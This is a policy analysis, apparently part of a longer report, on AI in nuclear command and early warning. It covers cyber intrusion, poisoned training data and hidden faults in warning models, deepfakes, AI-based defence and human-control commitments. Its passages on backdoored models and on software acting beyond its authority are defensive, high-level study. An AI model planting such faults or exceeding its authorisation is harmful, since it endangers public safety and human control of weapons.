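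### How likely such access is

Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave their teams a worst case. They consider an exploit this powerful unlikely unless a country has built a highly centralised NC3 system with very few backups. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay writes that the difficulties of gaining remote access to NC3 and controlling it covertly "cannot be overstated". The game is evidence of how people act once they believe they have such access, but it does not measure how often they would have it.

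A network's layout affects how confident an attacker can be that an attack will work. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* explains that a network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker can expect to achieve a lot with one break-in. A network with many small hubs and several paths between them keeps working after losses. If an order can travel by four independent paths and an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of cutting each one, the chance of cutting all four is about 41 per cent. But if all four run the same software, one flaw might open them all. Extra paths also cost money and make the network more complex. If they also carry conventional military traffic, an attacker who wants to disrupt only conventional forces may damage nuclear command by mistake.

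Research using past cyber operations, war games and surveys has found little evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. Schneider still argues that attacks on a nuclear network are most likely to cause escalation when they exploit people's trust in data.

### False signals and corrupted software

False sensor inputs could show officers missiles that don't exist or hide real ones. A nuclear-armed state has little reason to fake its own all-out attack, because the victim might retaliate. But it might want to hide a real attack, or to cause so many false alarms that officers stop trusting their screens. A third country might fake an attack to make two rivals fight.

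The best check is again a second kind of sensor whose data reach officers by a separate route. Unlike an accident, an attack can deliberately target both sensors at once, but the attacker would have to fake a satellite report and a radar track that agreed in place and time, which is much harder than deceiving one sensor. Software strengthens this check if it compares the separate feeds and reports any conflict. But if one program merges the feeds and shows officers only the result, an attacker might need to deceive only that program.

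An attacker could also corrupt training data or software long before a crisis. A model trained on altered or mislabelled recordings might work normally for years but fail on one kind of signal. Engineers can look for this by testing the model on recordings that its supplier has never handled, and by running an older program beside it. They can also verify that the installed software matches the version they approved. Computers do this well. As with NORAD's message checks, however, a match shows only that nobody has altered the software since approval, not that the approved version was sound.

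Machine learning makes inspection harder because engineers can read a written rule but not the criterion a model has learned. They must rely more on tests, which are already poor at finding very rare errors. A deliberate fault would be even harder to find, because its author could make it depend on conditions that testers were unlikely to try.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, recommends testing nuclear-related AI for manipulation by an adversary as well as for ordinary false alarms. It also recommends testing the software together with its users. This matters because an officer who knows what the raw data should look like may notice a deception that the program fails to detect. The case for these precautions is based on how such systems work, not on a known attack of this kind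 on nuclear warning.

### Fabricated audio and video

A deepfake, a convincing fabricated recording or image, can reach a leader without passing through any warning system. Dumbacher (2025) argues in the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* that this is a nuclear danger because the president alone decides on a launch, perhaps within minutes. Erin Dumbacher, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who recently worked at the Pentagon, points out that President Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes from his own phone. She also expects officials checking a warning to look at foreign leaders' statements, news reports and social media, so a fake could enter the evidence they use to confirm an attack.

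Deepfakes about war are already common:

- In 2022, shortly after Russia's invasion, a widely shared fake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023, another led people to believe that President Putin had announced full mobilisation.
- Someone imitated the voice of the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to seek information from his counterparts, according to the Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes, nuclear weapons*. The same article describes AI-generated falsehoods during the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, both of which have nuclear weapons.
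- After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, fake footage showed the sinking of the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, as the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Information Disorder and Irregular Warfare* reports.

Dumbacher cites no case in which a deepfake changed a nuclear decision. The closest example is in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), where Polina Sinovets argues that Russian disinformation about a "dirty bomb" in October 2022, including deepfakes, risked a war with NATO. The same issue has three hypothetical scenarios by Herbert Lin in which AI contributes to nuclear escalation.

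Some evidence suggests that experienced staff can also be fooled. GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* reports that Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, inserted fakes into a NATO planning experiment in late 2025 and found experienced war planners susceptible. The company stands to benefit from that finding, and the brief article gives no error rates.

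A deepfake alone is unlikely to look like a nuclear attack for long, because a video cannot make satellites and radars detect missiles. Dumbacher's more plausible fear is that a deepfake would change how a leader interprets a real event, such as a Russian missile test. As the earlier Bayes' rule example showed, a leader who already fears an attack has more reason to believe a single alarm. A deepfake that created this fear could make an ordinary false alarm believable even though the enemy had done nothing.

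Fakes about a government's own forces are the easiest to expose. The American navy can quickly find out whether one of its carriers has sunk, but it cannot telephone a rival's command post to confirm an order to mobilise. The main ways to check a claim about a rival's forces are to trace the recording to its source and to contact the rival government through a channel that both sides already trust. Software can help trace recordings because it can examine far more of them than analysts can, but software that summarises reports without their sources would make tracing harder.

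Dumbacher wants intelligence agencies to clearly label machine-generated material, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, already does in its reports. This would help only with honest suppliers, because forgers will not label their fakes. Proof that a recording is genuine would be more useful, since officials could treat everything else as unverified. But under that rule, a leader in a nuclear crisis might dismiss a rival's genuine reassurance as a fake. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* describes operations that make real things look false. In one case, a faulty analysis of an image drew more than 600,000 views on X.

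More broadly, Dumbacher proposes giving intelligence officers a fixed period to validate the information behind a nuclear decision. The delay would matter little before an American first strike, when no incoming warheads would limit the time to decide. During an apparent attack, it could rule out launching on warning. She accepts this, arguing that the United States can put accuracy before speed because it has a capable second strike.

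### AI as a defender

Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning but allow it in cybersecurity. In War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp mentioned continuing work on AI in only one part of NC3, which was also cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists lists finding software flaws and unusual activity among the lower-risk uses of AI, with clearer benefits and more manageable failures. Such agreement is unusual in the debate about AI and nuclear weapons. It exists because engineers can search for flaws in peacetime, confirm each one and repair it before an attacker finds it.

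Attackers can use similar tools, and NTI's *Risky Business* predicts that AI will have both good and bad effects on the security of nuclear command. Suppose a network contains 100 flaws and the defender's software finds 80. If an attacker's software also finds 80% of flaws, independently of the defender's, it will find about 16 of the 20 the defender missed. The defender does better if both programs tend to find the same flaws, or if the attacker can't examine the code. The defender benefits only after engineers repair the flaws they have found, and until then the list of flaws would be a valuable target.

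A defensive program also gives attackers more software to target. A monitor that reads traffic across the whole network could become the kind of central hub that Schneider warns about. Commercial products add suppliers whose code and staff the military must trust, and the Federation says proposals to use such products in NC3 raise new questions about reliability standards. It cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 as an example of the tension that arises when a supplier and the government are not aligned.

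The benefits of using AI to search copies of the code offline probably outweigh the risks, because a mistake would waste an engineer's time but not affect a live warning. A monitor on the live network is also defensible if it can read traffic but not change it, and if the network works normally with the monitor switched off. A monitor that can block messages is harder to justify, because a successful attacker could use it to silence a sensor or delay an order.

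The Federation warns of "function creep", in which a support tool gradually takes on more sensitive work. A program that detects intruders might later start rating how much officers should trust each sensor, which would make it part of early warning. The Federation wants a new review, testing and authorisation before any such change.

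## Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear use

Governments have mostly promised that a person will make the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a narrower commitment than reviewing every new AI use. The United States, Britain, France and China have all made this promise in some form, and Congress has put a version into American law. The texts differ in how much of the process from sensor to launch they cover, and none gives other countries a way to check compliance.

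### Three statements by governments

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body, recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, suggested that year that the government promise not to use AI for such decisions. He told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the proposed promise odd because they couldn't see why anyone would use AI that way. They let the promise into the next policy document largely because they had more pressing concerns.

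The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, commits the United States to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before a system can take a step. The commitment covers all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use.

Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise the same year, in a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions on nuclear use. Horowitz cites the paper as a promise not to integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. The paper's wording is broader in that it also covers the information behind a decision, but it requires human involvement and does not exclude AI.

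In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that each government put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting. He said "I wouldn't call it an agreement," but he considers it a win by the standards of arms control with China.

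### What Congress has written into law

Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces one section of the fiscal 2025 act in full. The section begins with a "sense of Congress", or formal opinion, that AI could strengthen early warning and communications but needs particular care. It then states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the working of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

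An earlier House version was closer to the Nuclear Posture Review. According to Mondaq's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*, it affirmed the policy of keeping a human in the loop for critical actions that "inform and implement" the President's decisions. The final statement of policy covers carrying out those decisions but no longer mentions informing them.

Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes the FY2025 NDAA's requirement for positive human action as a policy that Biden and Xi had both accepted. But the two presidents spoke about who decides to use nuclear weapons, while the act is about how people carry out that decision. Vaddi thinks the act's wording might also require each commander with delegated authority to act personally.

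The FY2025 NDAA section on AI and nuclear weapons has little legal force. It doesn't prohibit any particular system, require any report or set a penalty. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures human control of the final authorisation. The text is weaker than that, since it only declares what AI "should not" compromise.

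The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). One of the most notable created a committee of senior officials to set AI policy for the whole Pentagon.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill's ban applies to the Secretary of Defense, covers only launch, and allows exceptions in other statutes. Adding "detonation" could matter for a weapon like Poseidon, which a person might send to sea long before its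 software had to decide whether to attack. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) describes another bill that would cover both launch and detonation.

None of this was law by mid-November 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed a week earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House committee's text left more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update its directive on autonomous systems. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint text, with little time left and control of both about to change.

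| Text | Detection and advice | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Transmission and launch | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Human in the loop for "critical" actions | Human in the loop | Human in the loop for "critical" actions | Policy that a later administration can replace |
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | Human involvement in critical actions | Human control | Human involvement in critical actions | Political promise |
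| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered | Political promise |
| Defence act for fiscal 2025 | General call for care | Assumes that the President decides | Human action required; AI should not weaken checks on orders | Policy in statute, without a ban or penalty |
| Senate committee draft for fiscal 2027 | General rules on testing and supervision | AI prohibited | No separate nuclear rule | Not yet law |

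### What "informing and executing" adds

A promise that humans will make the final decision still allows software to do the work leading up to it. If software classifies a launch as an attack and the President follows its recommended response, a human has made the decision, as Biden and Xi promised, even if nobody checked the software's work. The Patriot shootdowns showed that a person who approves a machine's conclusion may do little to catch its mistakes.

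The word "informing" in the Nuclear Posture Review closes part of this gap, because it means a person must also take part in the critical steps that produce the President's information. AI can still be involved in those steps. McGuire calls "no AI in NC3" a "profoundly wrong" summary of the American position. He expects AI to be very useful in early warning and places the limit at the decision to use the weapons. But if that were the only limit, the word "informing" would be redundant.

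The commitment doesn't define "critical", so how much it adds depends on which actions the word covers. Northrop Grumman's false-track filter, for example, might discard about 5,200 of the 6,500 possible missile events that operators track each month. If discarding a track is critical to informing the President, an officer would have to approve every discard, and the filter would save no work. If only the final warning is critical, the officer could meet the requirement without ever seeing a real missile that the filter had discarded. Lowering a track's priority instead of deleting it would be a reasonable middle course.

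It is also becoming harder to tell which software informs a nuclear decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a Pentagon plan to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to analyse the incoming information. One of the plan's priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. A program bought for conventional war could therefore supply information for a nuclear decision without anyone having reviewed it for that purpose.

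The word "executing" covers what happens after the President has decided. Vaddi imagines a president approving one broad option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and attack their targets without further approval. No American nuclear delivery system works this way now. Such an attack would be consistent with the Biden–Xi sentence, because a human made the original decision, but it would be harder to reconcile with the requirement to keep a human in the loop for executing that decision.

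The same difference matters for Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. A ban on letting AI decide might allow it, since they claim the president has already decided. The 2025 act's wording is less likely to allow it, because a choice entered months before an attack is hardly a human action "in execution". A bunker crew like Perimeter's could meet either standard, even if its orders left it no judgment to make.

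### Policy in late 2026 and the missing states

The Trump administration had not withdrawn the promise of human control. Vaddi reported that a Pentagon spokesperson, asked about the department's dispute with Anthropic, said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons and that no change was under consideration. Taken literally, this is narrower than the 2022 text because it does not mention informing or executing those decisions. But a short answer to a journalist is weak evidence that the administration has abandoned the rest.

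The policies around that promise were changing. Mediafax's *SUA dezvoltă o nouă strategie nucleară*, citing NBC News, reported that the Pentagon was preparing a new nuclear strategy. The reported proposals concern short-range weapons for a regional war and do not address AI. Liang reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy in January 2026 requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and that President Trump told the Pentagon in June to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. If suppliers can't add their own restrictions, legal prohibitions matter more, and the 2025 act contains no clear ban.

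Horowitz's list of states that have promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions doesn't include Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. He gives the list only as an example, so a state missing from it could still have made such a promise. But Vaddi's account of how the promise spread from the United States to Britain, France and China also leaves out Russia. McGuire thinks Russia has more reason to want automation because it doubts that its people would carry out a launch order and fears losing its leaders in a first strike. Russia also still has Perimeter in some form.

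In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) sees a growing international consensus that machines must not replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. He calls the principle "necessary" but "insufficient" because governments have not agreed on definitions or held sustained discussions about how each would apply it.

### Making human control practical

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. These safeguards could apply to the evidence, the time people have to examine it, or the software.

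One safeguard would forbid officers to present a warning as a confirmed attack until two kinds of sensor, with their data processed by separate software, had both detected it. This would guard against a single fault that looks like an attack, such as the Soviet satellite error of 1983. The rule would have to specify what happens if one sensor is broken or under attack. Otherwise, an enemy could prevent confirmation by destroying a radar. Another state could observe the radars and satellites, but it could not tell whether their data reached officers by separate routes or whether a president would wait for both sensors to confirm an attack.

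A minimum review period addresses haste and the temptation to accept a machine's first answer. Erin Dumbacher has proposed something similar for checking the intelligence behind a nuclear decision. A written rule would be almost impossible for another state to verify, and leaders could drop it in a crisis. A physical delay would be easier to verify. If a state stored its warheads away from its missiles, inspectors could check that the warheads were not in place, and satellites might see crews bringing them back. Kimball wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would make such delays easier to accept. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026, so the two countries would need a new agreement on inspections.

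Limits on AI in early-warning systems would address errors that designers did not foresee and the false confidence that a polished assessment can create. Horowitz suggests that states might agree on human involvement in these systems, which would be less restrictive than excluding AI. A bill by Kirsten Gillibrand (U.S. Senate, 2026) would classify any use of AI related to nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence". According to Liang, it would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out of its draft. All these limits would be very hard for outsiders to verify, because a radar looks the same whichever program processes its data.

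Test standards address software that is unreliable from the start or becomes unreliable after a change. Under the Coons–Reed bill, officials would review a system before development and again before use, and each approval would last three years. Testers would have to try the system against adversaries that adapt and check that later changes had not weakened its safety features. Another state could read the published standards but could not confirm that a secret system had passed them.

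The bill's testing rules may also not cover missile-warning software. They apply only to systems covered by the bill's general policy, and the bill's exceptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A lawyer could argue that missile-warning software is therefore exempt from both the policy and the testing rules. The ban on letting AI decide to launch would still apply. Liang also notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office responsible for testing by two-thirds.

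The Senate committee's draft would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and the House bill has a similar programme. Both address an organisation's failure to learn from its own mistakes, and such records could have helped Patriot crews.

Notifying another state of an accident is meant to stop it from mistaking the accident for an attack. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. If a drone strayed across a border, the other side could compare the explanation with its own radar records. It could not check an explanation of a false alarm inside a command post this way. Brezhnev learned of the 1979 American false alarm from the press, and without those reports Moscow might not have known about it.

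Kimball also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. They would guard against software that acts beyond what it is authorized to do, or two automated systems that escalate in response to each other. A faulty firebreak could also block a genuine order, so the design would need care. Engineers from different countries could discuss how to build firebreaks without revealing where they had installed them, but then neither side could confirm that the other had installed any.

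Kimball adds regular reports by military officials and independent audits. An auditor with access to secret systems could find rules that had not been put into practice. But a rival would have little reason to trust an auditor chosen by the inspected state, and few states would let a foreign one in.

### The problem of inspection

Traditional arms control depends on things that inspectors can count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Experts from both sides could check these readings against an agreed standard.

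No comparable measurement exists for an AI system. Even if inspectors had a learned model's code, they could not reliably predict everything it would do, because research into how such models work internally is still immature. A state that promises human control would also have as much trouble proving that its machine is off as a state making an automated threat has proving that its machine is on. Inspectors could confirm that an officer is in the command post, but not how free the officer is to refuse.

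Secrecy makes these promises harder to verify. An inspector could use a map of how warning data reaches the President to find a missing safeguard, but an attacker could use the same map to find where to break in. States therefore have good reason to withhold it even if they are keeping their promises.

Another objection is that strict limits could block safety improvements. Agahi expects AI to help operators recognise false alarms, compare a suspected launch with known missile signatures and detect faulty sensors. A ban on all AI in warning systems would rule out these uses along with the dangerous ones. It might also leave states with old software whose faults are just as hard for a rival to see. The objection is strong against a general ban but much weaker against a rule requiring a separate data path or a person who can see what the software has discarded.

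### Rules that work without inspection

Verification matters most when keeping a promise would leave a state worse off if its rival cheated, as destroying missiles could. But a state that guards against its own false alarms benefits whatever its rival does. In a hypothetical example, two states each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of launching by mistake. If one reduces its chance to 1 in 10,000, the combined risk falls from about 2 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 1,000, even if the other changes nothing.

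McGuire makes a similar argument for leaving the launch decision to the President. The United States has planned for the loss of its leaders and expects its forces to obey a valid order, so automating the decision would add substantial risk for very little benefit. A state that fears one strike could stop its whole command from giving orders might need better communications or more survivable weapons before it would accept the same rule.

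Confidence-building measures, which try to reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits, also require less proof than a treaty. Sixty countries have endorsed a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which Horowitz regards as the start of shared norms. He thinks even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding a war that neither intended. A state could explain how it tests warning software, or what a person must do before its forces launch, without handing over code or network maps. Its rival might not believe everything it heard, but could compare the stated procedure with what it later saw in exercises and crises.

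In 2024, the United States and China made matching statements about keeping humans in control of nuclear use. Scharre and Depp, in War on the Rocks, call China's public commitment a "valuable first step" but say that much work remains. China gave up little to make the commitment, and it can't be verified, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese systems work. But it gives American officials grounds to ask what China means by human control, and Chinese officials can ask whether the United States still applies its own promise to the information its President receives.
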